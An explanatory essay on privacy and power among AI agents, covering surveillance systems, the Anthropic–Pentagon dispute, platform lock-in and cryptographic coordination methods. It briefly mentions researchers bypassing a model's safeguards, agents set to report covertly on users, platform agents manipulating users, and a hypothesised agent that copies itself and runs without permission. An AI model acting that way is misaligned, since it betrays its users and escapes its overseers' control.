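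University researchers found that some of the most common workplace monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other details with hundreds of outside firms without clearly disclosing it.

Burger King's headset chatbot, Patty, is closer to an agent. According to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), it alerts staff when a soda fountain is running low and tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you". Cashiers can hardly get the help without being monitored, since both functions use the same headset.

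Jeong and colleagues showed in June 2026 that an organisation can set a commercial agent to report on the person using it, though they knew of no case outside research. Staff would have trouble noticing such reporting, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

### Companies with consumer assistants

Even when people use an assistant at home, where no employer monitors them, the company that runs it may have to keep what they type. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, because news publishers suing the company wanted them as possible evidence. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

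The users had no part in the lawsuit, and many had presumably written about matters they considered private. Removing names protects them less than it would in a table of figures, because a description of someone's job, town and illness may still identify them. An agent's log would also contain what the agent had read in their mail.

The leak at Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, exposed agents' records directly. Besides the secret tokens, the open database held private messages between agents, and some messages contained keys to the owners' accounts with other services. In both cases, information that people had supplied for one purpose became available for another, though no company was deliberately spying on its users.

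*What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in March 2026, argues that consumer AI firms are finding it impossible to honour their privacy commitments as they take on military and government contracts.

### Intelligence agencies and police

In November 2026, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* reported that intelligence agencies appear to be using AI to gather and interpret huge amounts of public and private data. These tools can probably analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and pick out targets. Privacy International thinks this use of AI may matter as much for surveillance as the spread of the unencrypted internet did in the 1990s.

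The words "appear" and "probably" are important here because the researchers concentrated on the United Kingdom and had to rely on leaks, procurement notices, public statements and what similar tools can do elsewhere. The evidence is firmer that intelligence agencies use AI to read. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 said publicly that their agencies used it to summarise material and find key information in large collections, though this doesn't show whose data it reads.

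Several police, military and welfare systems are better documented. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six of them, using sources gathered mainly in July and August 2025. These systems show what can happen once someone combines records about people, though none is a fleet of language-model agents.

| System | Place | Use | Status when studied |
|---|---|---|---|
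| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Xinjiang, China | Combines police and civilian data on residents | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Recognises faces in the metro | Expanding |
| Lavender | Gaza | Identifies targets for the Israeli military | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public places | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flags possible welfare fraud | Ended by the city |
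| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read vehicle number plates | Expanding |

Sania and colleagues call a system centralized if executive authorities control it and it draws on many sources of data. They rank IJOP and Sfera as the most centralized. IJOP combines medical, biometric, location, electricity and communications data, and officials have used it to detain Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Sfera was introduced as a convenient way to pay for the metro, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported being arrested just before major holidays, before they had done anything.

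Authorities in Xinjiang used simple rules to choose whom to detain, although the data came from advanced cameras. Inexpensive AI that can read such data makes this kind of system easier to run, but a state that has collected enough data can do great harm without it.

### Did fragmentation protect people?

Flock's network is the most fragmented of the six. Flock, a private company, supplies the cameras in more than 6,000 American cities, and separate customers, including businesses and residents' associations, own the data their cameras collect. In principle, a police force would have to ask each owner for its data.

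Sania and colleagues found that informal sharing let federal agencies get around state laws on number-plate data. Police had to record a reason for each search, but the reasons were often so vague that auditors could not tell whether the search was proper. Flock could not detect abuse by its own users. The network was hard for anyone to shut down because responsibility was spread among Flock, the police and the camera owners.

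Splitting up ownership may do little to protect privacy when every member can search everything, because people's privacy then depends on the least careful member. Suppose 50 police departments can each search a whole network, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of running an improper search for an outside agency. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

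Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, the only system that officials formally dismantled, had a single, identifiable operator. The city ended it after audits for bias and after finding in testing that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. A central operator can therefore stop a harmful system if it allows independent audits and acts on them. The operators in Moscow and Xinjiang face no comparable check.

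Fragmentation may still offer some protection. Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later work. They also didn't compare how much harm each system had done, and nothing they report about Flock resembles the mass detentions in Xinjiang. But their evidence counts against assuming that a decentralized system is private because nobody is in charge of it.

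### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over domestic surveillance. Anthropic's contracts allowed foreign intelligence work but excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the right to use the company's AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February, and on 4 March the company received a letter designating it a supply-chain risk. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the company's view that the designation covers only work done directly under the department's contracts.

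The department had acted under two laws, and the courts have reached opposite conclusions about them. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with it.

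On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority held that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

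On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) judged a rehearing likely from three earlier cases. Unless the full court intervenes, the September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work its contractors do for it.

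The lawsuits concern whether the government may exclude a supplier, so they don't settle whether AI-driven surveillance of Americans is lawful. The department can buy from a company that sets fewer conditions. A supplier's contract terms may delay such surveillance, but only a law that binds every supplier and agency can prohibit it.

### What the law limits

Two principles in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply directly to agents' records. The first, purpose limitation, requires an organisation to say why it is collecting personal data and forbids later uses that conflict with that reason, unless the person agrees or a law permits them. The building's manager may use bids to assign slots and settle disputed bills, but selling C's end-of-month bids to a lender would probably conflict with the reason they were collected.

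Data minimisation limits an organisation to the data its purpose requires. The auction assigns the same slots without asking households for their reasons, which makes it harder for the orchestrator's operator to argue that it had to ask. A less intrusive alternative can therefore affect what an operator may lawfully collect.

Agents make both principles hard to apply. "Helping A" as a purpose could cover almost anything, and an agent can't tell whether an email matters until it has read it. It makes more sense to limit what the agent keeps and passes on than to expect it to read only relevant messages. The law may also protect inferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data which indirectly reveal sensitive facts count as sensitive. In that case, publishing a spouse's name could disclose someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a charging record that reveals regular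 hospital visits could count as health data.

Employers in Europe can rarely rely on consent to monitor staff, who may fear the consequences of refusing. They normally need another legal ground and must keep monitoring proportionate. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his messages to his brother and fiancée on a work account. It found that the Romanian courts had failed to check whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or could have used a less intrusive method.

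The EU's AI Act also bans systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other physical signals, except for medical or safety reasons. A headset that listens for "please" would probably fall outside the ban because it detects words, not feelings. American rules are patchier. New York requires employers to tell new staff in writing about electronic monitoring, and *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses’ Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* (Arria, 2026) describes other state legislatures hurrying to respond to abuses.

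These limits are weakest for the bodies with the most power to coerce people. The GDPR does not cover national security. Privacy International found that British intelligence agencies can obtain exemptions from data protection, human rights and equality laws, and that the Investigatory Powers Act, which governs their surveillance, leaves serious gaps. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data also exempts intelligence and police work, so its restrictions don't prevent the use of Sfera against protesters.

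### Reasons to keep records

Some data collection protects people. Jeong and colleagues point out that banks already monitor payments for suspicious activity and alert regulators, and that social media companies look for signs of suicide or self-harm and sometimes call emergency services. An agent with access to someone's savings gives thieves a new way to steal them, and a bank would struggle to spot an unusual payment without a record of how that customer normally spends.

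Records also help people challenge those with power over them. A worker who suspects that an employer's agent gives the worst shifts to one ethnic group needs the log of its decisions to prove it. If police had filled in Flock's search records properly, auditors could have used them to check how police were using the system. The remedy there is to collect more information about the searches, which doesn't require collecting more about the drivers.

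The law allows for such records but doesn't require operators to keep everything. Even the AI Act's six-month minimum for the logs of high-risk systems doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. If households had 14 days to dispute a charge, the building's manager could delete each bid after that, leaving 14 nights on file instead of 180. But with only 14 days of bids, the manager would be unlikely to detect that two households had been taking turns to bid low since the spring.

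## Who gains power from running the coordinator

The manager runs the building's charging system, and so decides whether bids are kept for 14 days or 180. The operator of a coordinator can also set the rules, such as who may bid and what the winners pay. It can exclude an agent, or steer agents' choices by ranking the options they see. It can also use what it sees, for example by raising the minimum price on a night when it knows that A has to drive to a hospital.

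How much of each power an operator has depends on what it runs:

| Operator | Setting rules | Ranking and steering | Excluding | Using what it sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's owner | Writes the plan and the agents' instructions | Chooses which agent gets which task | Can stop giving an agent work | Has all instructions and results |
| Marketplace | Sets fees and the auction rule | Orders the search results | Can close an account | Has bids, searches and deals |
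| Identity issuer | Decides who qualifies for a credential | Has little, unless it grades agents | Can revoke a credential that many markets require | Knows who applied, and perhaps where agents use the credential |
| Model provider | Sets terms of use and trains the model's behaviour | Can affect how the model weighs options | Can withdraw the model | Receives whatever the agent sends to the model |

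An operator that loses one of these powers can sometimes get the same result with another. If a court bars a marketplace from excluding a rival charging company, the marketplace can still list it eightieth. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, most agents contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw, so eightieth place would be nearly as bad as exclusion.

Steering is also the hardest power to notice. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that users often can't see the most important decisions, such as which options the agent left out and which provider it chose by default. An agent arranging a holiday might book the train, hotel and insurance with its platform's partners, each slightly more expensive than an alternative, without any single booking looking suspicious.

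### What the building's operator could charge

The four households reached a total value of 13 euros when they traded only with their neighbours in the line C–D–B–A, starting with the slots at C and D, compared with 16 euros under a central operator. The operator could therefore charge up to 3 euros a night (75 cents per household), or 1,095 euros a year, before the households as a group would do better without it.

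This limit depends on what the households could get without the operator, not on the operator's costs. If they could only draw lots, which yields 11 euros on average, the operator could charge up to 5 euros. If every household could trade with every other, local trade would also yield 16 euros, and the operator could charge nothing.

An operator therefore gains by making the alternative worse. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) gives the example of eBay, which forbids users from exchanging contact details through its site and looks for attempts to do so. The equivalent in the building would be a rule against households arranging swaps among themselves.

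### Why leaving is hard

The 3-euro limit assumes that the households can all leave at once. Suppose they take turns in the four positions, so that over time each gets a quarter of the total. Each household would then average 4 euros a night with the operator, before the fee, and 3.25 with local trade. With no trade, each would average 1.50, because C and D would keep slots worth a total of 6 euros.

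If the operator charges each household 2 euros, each is left with 2 euros. If all four left together, each would get 3.25 euros. But a household that left alone would get only 1.50 euros, because the other three deal only through the operator and it would have nobody to trade with. The operator could therefore raise the fee to 2.50 euros each, or 10 euros for the building, before leaving alone became worthwhile.

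Economists call this a network effect: a service is worth more to each user when others use it too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) distinguishes this direct kind from an indirect kind, in which users stay on a platform because developers have built so much for it. The paper predicts that AI will weaken some network effects, because a new marketplace can use agents to generate activity at almost no cost. This works only if the marketplace's problem is a lack of activity. Adding a thousand bidders to a rival charging app, for example, wouldn't create a third charging slot.

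An agent's memory also makes it costly to switch operators. Suppose a new agent takes 90 days to learn a household's habits, and until then its choices cost the household an extra 50 cents a night. Switching then costs 45 euros, so the old operator can charge about 12 cents a night more than a rival for a year before the household would save money by switching. Kapoor and colleagues expect this lock-in to be stronger than any website's, because an agent may have learned about its user over years. They point out that in 2025 ChatGPT could already refer to all of a user's past conversations, and Google's Gemini could draw on a user's search history.

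Reputation has a similar effect on sellers. An agent with 500 successful deals on one marketplace has to start over on another if it can't transfer its record. It may have to cut its prices there to attract its first customer, so the old marketplace can raise its commission by a similar amount without losing the agent.

### Advantages that grow

Stronger agents tend to get better prices, as the bargaining experiments found, and their owners can spend the extra money on still stronger agents. Reid and colleagues call this a capability-wealth feedback loop. Whether the loop starts depends on how much the owner trades. In Anthropic's trial market, the stronger model was worth about 2.50 dollars a deal. If a stronger agent costs 50 dollars more a month, its owner needs 20 deals a month to cover the difference. A family making two deals a month is better off with the cheaper agent. A company making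 1,000 gains a net 2,450 dollars a month, which it can spend on more computing power.

The loop would slow if extra computing power brought smaller and smaller improvements. It would also slow if everyone upgraded, since a strong seller gains much of its advantage from facing a weak buyer. Both sides would then be paying for agents whose advantages mostly cancel out, and whoever sold them the computing power would be the most certain to gain. Tomašev and colleagues foresee a race of this kind, which they call high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency share trading.

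Reputation can grow in the same way even if no agent is better than another. Suppose one charging agent has three good reviews and an equally good rival has one. Each new customer chooses between them with probability proportional to their number of reviews, then gives the chosen agent another good review. The first agent can expect 75 of the next 100 customers, and its expected share stays at 75 per cent however long this continues, even if its early lead was an accident. If customers favour the leader more strongly than that, the lead tends to grow.

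Reid and colleagues suggest taxes, ceilings or occasional resets, which are easier to apply to reputation scores than to prices because the infrastructure already records the scores. They acknowledge that nobody has yet observed agents capturing their environment in this way at scale.

Concentration needn't harm anyone, either. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that firms using agents will tend to grow if each extra unit of output costs them less than the one before, and may spread across many industries. But it cautions that a large firm doesn't always have market power, and that market power doesn't always hurt consumers. A monopoly operator that charged the building 1 euro a night would leave the households 2 euros better off than local trade, but only its own restraint or outside rules would keep the fee at 1 euro.

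### How open systems become central again

A peer protocol lets agents communicate without a central operator. But each agent still needs a model, a machine to run on and usually some proof of identity, and a few companies may supply these to everyone. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) predicts that the power to coordinate will gather wherever access to models, computing, cloud services and technical standards is concentrated.

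This effect can be strong at the model layer. A company that supplies the model for 600 of 1,000 equally talkative peers can see 84 per cent of their conversations. It could also end those conversations by withdrawing the model, unless the agents had a substitute.

Identity can become centralized even when a system's designers try to prevent it. Tomašev and colleagues propose identifiers that an agent or its owner controls without a central authority, so that the agent can keep its identity across platforms. The agent would prove its record with verifiable credentials, which are statements signed by an issuer. For example, a marketplace could sign a statement that a seller had completed 500 deals, and a buyer elsewhere could check the signature. This would solve the beginner's problem if the buyer trusts the issuer.

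The same paper discusses letting regulators revoke credentials and perhaps banning deals with unregistered agents. An agent would then still own its identifier but could do little with it once an issuer withdrew the credential.

No issuer has that position yet. Reid and colleagues compare the gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. They see nobody with the standing or funding to do the same for agents, and they warn that companies may become locked in to one vendor's identity system. Payment companies are already building part of such a system. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to buy things, and the merchant and the banks can tell that an agent made the purchase.

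### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, while its other models stayed available.

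Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Mythos 5 return first, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

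The immediate damage was small, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few companies can have depended on it. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) describes the suspensions as the first time a government had blocked a live model of this kind. Gartner advised companies that did depend on Fable 5 to decide for each task which other model could take over. Work that needed the most capable model might have to go back to people. A fleet that had relied on Fable 5 for a year would have been disrupted much more, because all its agents would have lost their model on the same evening, whether they worked under an orchestrator or as peers.

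Forrester's *Total Recall* blames dependence on a single supplier and recommends testing replacements in advance, running some models locally and finding suppliers in other regions. Adding a supplier can lower or raise the risk, depending on how the work is divided. Suppose each of two suppliers has an independent 5 per cent chance of a long withdrawal this year. If either can do all the work, the fleet stops only when both fail, and the risk falls to 0.25 per cent. If one supplier's model does the planning and the other's does the coding, either failure stops the fleet, and the risk rises to 9.75 per cent. Two suppliers under the same government may also fail together.

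The order caused a pause, and the government's power to exclude also gained it a say over Anthropic's releases and a better view of what the company knows. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to test future models and advance copies of its reports on misuse. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the Commerce Department cited these commitments as its reason for lifting the controls, and kept the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

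If better identity checks had shown Anthropic each user's nationality, it could have cut off only foreigners and let Americans carry on. The restriction would have been less disruptive, but perhaps also easier to keep in place, because fewer customers would have complained.

### Agents that answer to their users

Kapoor and colleagues want agents that work only for the user, as a lawyer represents one side, rather than between two sides, as a matchmaker does. Today's platforms are intermediaries that serve their own interests and largely decide what the two sides can do. A "platform agent" would have the same role but also have as much information about its user as a close friend does, which would make it much better at manipulation than an advertisement aimed at millions.

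The alternative is an "agent advocate", which would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. In the building, an advocate would tell A about a cheaper charger across the street, even though the operator would lose a customer. Advocates could also make it easier to leave, because four households' agents could each promise to switch if the other three did. The agents could arrange this in seconds, while the households might need several meetings.

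Kapoor and colleagues think platform agents are the more likely outcome, because platforms already have the users, the data and billions invested in models. An advocate also needs a model, and a platform that supplies one can forbid uses that draw customers away from it. They therefore call for open models that anyone can run, public funding to develop them, and affordable computing power. In 2025 they thought it would be some time before a personal device could run a good enough model, but in February 2026 *The Next Paradigm* called this an engineering reality.

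Giving users loyal agents is harder than giving them computing power. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will do what its user wants, and the company that makes an advocate may later decide to become a platform itself. Kapoor and colleagues raise both objections, and add that earlier attempts to decentralize the internet have often failed. Their main reply is that users' agents can get around network effects, for instance by creating a group chat that joins people on different messaging services. This works only if the services give the agent access.

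### Forcing the door open

Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for business customers in a way that kept other companies' AI assistants off the service and left only its own. When European regulators investigated, Meta offered rivals access for a fee. On 9 June 2026, as Kelvin Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore access until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Disobeying could cost Meta up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue.

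The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, thought the fee was too high for competitors to survive. The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) reports that she acted early because she believed competition in a fast-moving market can be lost long before a final decision. Meta said it would appeal and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that many European firms pay for. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission also rejected, in its full decision, Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out.

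Opening a closed system can remove most of an operator's ability to charge. In the line C–D–B–A, one extra link between B and C would raise the value of local trade to 16 euros and eliminate the operator's 3-euro margin. The operator could still charge for convenience, but the households would no longer need it to find the best allocation.

Kapoor and colleagues would go further than a single order. They suggest banning platforms from blocking agents' access to the pages people use, and perhaps requiring a direct software connection for authorised agents. They also want users to be able to take their data to a new provider. European law already gives people a right to move data they provided, but regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred from it. A household could take its calendar entries along, but perhaps not the old agent's conclusion that B always needs a full battery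 on Thursdays, which would take 90 days to relearn.

### What a centre is needed for

Dispersing power can also harm people. Suppose A's agent picks a price-comparison tool from a public directory, and the tool secretly copies A's data. Reid and colleagues point out that an open directory may have no board that can remove the tool and nobody A can complain to. Other agents may have written the tool. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute, which looked for signs of AI authorship in servers that offer tools to agents. The share of servers with such signs rose from 6 to 62 per cent in about a year.

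Punishing an agent that cheats is also difficult, because it can come back under a new name, and without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. In the worst case that Reid and colleagues consider, an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing power and keeps running without anyone's permission.

The June order is the best recent evidence that a centre can stop something quickly. Anthropic had to act the same day and could do so because the models ran only where it allowed. Nobody could have recalled an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues want more open models, though they accept that an economy of advocates would be riskier than one of platforms.

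But the order stopped only one supplier, and a central shutdown protects people only while few others have the same dangerous ability. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, which covers a single technique. If the finding is correct, the order took a model away from its users while attackers could still use other models for the same attack.

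The arguments for a centre also justify a smaller role than a platform normally takes. Someone has to issue credentials, revoke them and hear complaints, but none of those jobs requires the power to rank offers or to profit from what the bids reveal. In the building, the manager could issue one credential per flat and suspend an agent that floods the queue, while the households chose their own agents and a tenants' committee heard appeals.

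Kapoor and colleagues propose something similar for the wider economy. Independent "clearinghouses" would check agents' credentials, watch for fraud and collusion, and offer a remedy when a deal goes wrong. They don't expect clearinghouses to become the new platforms, because each would have only one function instead of the many that a platform bundles.

The card payment system, which proponents of the clearinghouse use as their model, suggests that a coordinator with one main job can still gain power. Shops can hardly refuse the cards that most customers carry, and in 2015 the European Union capped the fees that banks collect on each card payment. A clearinghouse that most agents had to use would see their deals and could shut any agent out. It would need a limit on its fees, a ban on selling what it learns, and a way for agents to appeal its decisions to someone it doesn't employ.

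## Coordinating without pooling private data

A clearinghouse barred from selling what it learns can still break that rule, suffer a break-in or receive a court order for its records. These events don't expose the bids if the clearinghouse never had them in readable form. Secure multiparty computation, a kind of cryptography, makes this possible by letting several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. It suits the charging auction well because the rising-price version needs only a yes or no from each household at each price.

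### Splitting an answer into shares

Suppose the building's manager, the tenants' committee and the electricity company each run a server, and the price rises one euro at a time. At each price, each agent's answer is 1 if it is still in or 0 if it is out. The agent splits this answer into three shares, a technique cryptographers call secret sharing. Each share is a whole number from 0 to 100. The agent picks two at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to its answer modulo 101 (the remainder after dividing by 101). It then sends one share to each server.

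At a price of 3 euros, A, B and C are still in and D is out. The shares might look like this:

| | Answer | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 57 | 88 | 58 |
| B | 1 | 12 | 73 | 17 |
| C | 1 | 95 | 34 | 74 |
| D | 0 | 30 | 64 | 7 |
| Total, modulo 101 | 3 | 93 | 57 | 55 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. The three totals sum to 205, which leaves a remainder of 3, so three households want the two slots and the price rises. At 4 euros, C drops out, and every agent sends fresh shares. The totals might now be 20, 71 and 12, which sum to 103 and leave a remainder of 2. The market clears at 4 euros, as it did in the open auction. The servers then combine each household's shares from this last round only to find out who won.

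No single server's column reveals who stayed in. Server 1 received 57 from A, but it would have been just as likely to receive 57 if A's answer had been 0. Two servers' columns together don't reveal it either. Servers 1 and 2 could compare A's shares, 57 and 88, but the answer would be 1 if the third share is 58 and 0 if it is 57, and no amount of computing power would let them determine which.

If all three servers collude, they can add up each household's shares at every price and learn as much as the manager of an ordinary rising-price auction, including the losers' exact values. The households therefore have to trust that at least one of the three operators is honest. They also need all three servers to keep working, since nobody can read a total with a share missing.

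Households can also learn about each other from the published totals. These were 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 as the price rose from 0 to 4 euros, which shows that one household dropped out at 2 and another at 4. Once A's and B's cars are charging, C can work out that D's value was 2, because C itself left at 4. The servers could prevent this by computing only whether more than two households remain. That takes more work, because servers can add shared numbers on their own but have to exchange messages to compare them.

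The servers also see which agents take part, so a household that is away should have its agent send shares of 0 instead of staying silent. The format leaves no room for a remark about a hospital, although an agent could still make one in a separate message. A dishonest agent could split a 3 into shares instead of a 1 to keep the price rising, unless the system requires a cryptographic proof that each answer is 0 or 1. The extra communication is small at this scale. If four agents each send three shares at each of five prices, they send 60 messages in total, compared with four in a sealed-bid auction.

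### The Danish sugar-beet auction

On 14 January 2008, Danish farmers traded contracts for growing sugar beet in an auction that used secret sharing. Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, who helped build the auction, describe it in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* as the first large-scale practical use of multiparty computation. The European Union had cut its support for sugar beet, so contracts needed to move to the farmers who could still grow it profitably.

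Finding an auctioneer was difficult. Danisco, the only company processing sugar beet in Denmark, could have used the bids against farmers when it renegotiated their contracts. But nobody could run the auction without Danisco, because it administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts. Hiring a consultancy would have cost too much.

Danisco, the growers' association and a research project therefore each ran one server. The 1,229 bidders stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, and their computers split and encrypted the bids before sending them. The servers searched for the price at which supply met demand. Demand falls and supply rises as the price goes up, so the servers could start in the middle of the price range and halve it with each comparison. This took about 12 comparisons, since 2¹² is 4,096.

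About 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands in the auction, which used three ordinary laptops as servers. Talviste (2015), in *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation*, puts the computation at about 30 minutes on a local network, most of it spent decrypting the shares. Bogetoft and colleagues did not time the auction itself.

At the end, the servers revealed the price and how much each farmer would trade at that price. What a farmer would have done at other prices stayed hidden, and Bogetoft and colleagues point out that this information would have been especially valuable to a monopolist such as Danisco.

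The auction showed that the method could handle more than a thousand bidders and real money. Because nobody could see the bids, parties with conflicting interests were spared a long negotiation over who would have access to them. About 80 per cent of the farmers who answered a survey said it was important that their bids stayed confidential. But the auction did not test resistance to attack, since the design assumed that all three parties would follow the protocol. Any two of them could have reconstructed the bids by pooling their shares. A research team did the work for free, so the auction gives little indication of what such a system would cost commercially.

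Collusion can become possible without anyone planning it. Talviste describes an Estonian industry association that used the same approach in 2011 to collect its members' financial figures. Three companies hosted the servers, but one person administered all of them and could have reconstructed the original figures. After two rounds, the association decided it didn't need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method.

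### Adding noise to a count

Secret sharing protects the inputs but does nothing about what the result reveals. If the building reports that three households want to charge tonight, and anyone knows the answers of the other three, they also know A's. Differential privacy limits such inferences by adding random noise to the result. A rule *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two sets of data *X* and *X*′ that differ in one person's entry, and any set *S* of possible results,

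Pr[*M*(*X*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*X*′) ∈ *S*].

A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. At *ε* = 0.5, changing A's answer can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely. Someone who gave even odds that A wanted to charge could become at most 62 per cent sure after seeing the result, even if they knew everyone else's answer.

One household changes a count by at most 1, so it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, with a scale of 1/*ε*. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/*ε*, or about 2.8 at *ε* = 0.5. With only four homes, that much noise makes the count useless. If the true count is 3, the noisy count will round to a different number 78 per cent of the time. But if 6,000 of a city's 10,000 households want to charge, the typical error is less than 0.05 per cent, and the electricity company can plan as well with the noisy count as with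 the real one.

Publishing a count every night weakens the protection, because the values of *ε* add up under the simplest accounting. After 30 nights at 0.5, the total is 15, and *e*¹⁵ is more than three million, so the guarantee offers almost no protection. To keep the month's total within 0.5, the city must use 1/60 each night, which raises the standard deviation to about 85, still small enough for the city's purposes.

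Noise also doesn't hide the answers from whoever adds it, or hide which agents reported. The three servers could solve the first problem by adding the noise while the answers are still split into shares.

### Allocating without revealing preferences

The city may want to assign charging slots as well as count demand, but it cannot do this well under ordinary differential privacy. Suppose each of 10,000 households wants either an early or a late slot, and there are plenty of both. A good allocation gives nearly everyone the slot they asked for, so publishing it reveals nearly everyone's request. If a rule gives each household its preferred slot with probability *q*, whichever slot that is, differential privacy requires *q* ≤ *e*^*ε*(1 − *q*). At *ε* = 0.5, *q* can be at most 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if slots were assigned by coin toss.

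Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Private Matchings and Allocations*, avoid this problem with a weaker guarantee called joint differential privacy. Everything the other households receive, taken together, can depend only slightly on A's request, though A's own slot can depend on it completely. This protects A even if every other household colludes, as long as A's slot stays private. In a shared garage, anyone who saw A's car charging would know A's slot.

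The method uses an auction in which nobody pays. Each type of slot has a price on a public "billboard", starting at zero. An agent without a slot bids for the type it would gain most from at current prices, and prices rise as bids come in. The system adds noise to its count of the bids, so the billboard reveals very little about any one household. Each agent can work out which slot it has from the billboard and its own preferences.

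The noise is harmless only if there are many identical copies of each good. Let *α* be the average loss of value per agent that the city will accept, on a scale where a slot is worth at most 1. Hsu and colleagues' proof requires a supply that grows roughly as 1/(*α*³*ε*), so halving the loss takes about eight times as many copies. They also prove that no method can do well when there are very few copies. With so few, an agent's own result can reveal what others wanted. In the building, for example, if C asks for one of two slots and doesn't get it, C can tell that two of its three neighbours wanted a slot more than it did.

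The method therefore suits a city with thousands of interchangeable slots much better than a building with two. Even in the city, it weakens the incentive to bid honestly, and whoever counts the bids can read them unless the agents send them as shares.

### Comparing lists and calendars

Sometimes two agents need to know only what they have in common. A might lend its slot to a neighbour, E, on nights when A is away and E needs to charge. Private set intersection finds the items that appear on both lists without revealing the rest. In one common method, each agent converts every date on its list into a number *h* and raises it to a secret power modulo a large prime, using *a* for A's agent and *b* for E's. The agents swap lists and raise each other's numbers to their own power. Since (*h*^*a*)^*b* = (*h*^*b*)^*a*, a date on both lists becomes the same number, while the others look random.

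*Distributed Agent Reasoning Across Independent Systems With Strict Data Locality* (2025) uses a simpler, related method, in which agents in separate organisations match records by comparing tokens computed with a secret key. The tokens hide the records from outsiders, but anyone with the key can compute the token for every possible date and look for matches. Data with few possible values therefore gets little protection from key holders.

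Even a perfect protocol reveals its result. If E's agent claims to need every night of the month, the intersection of the two lists shows every night A is away. Each agent also learns the length of the other's list.

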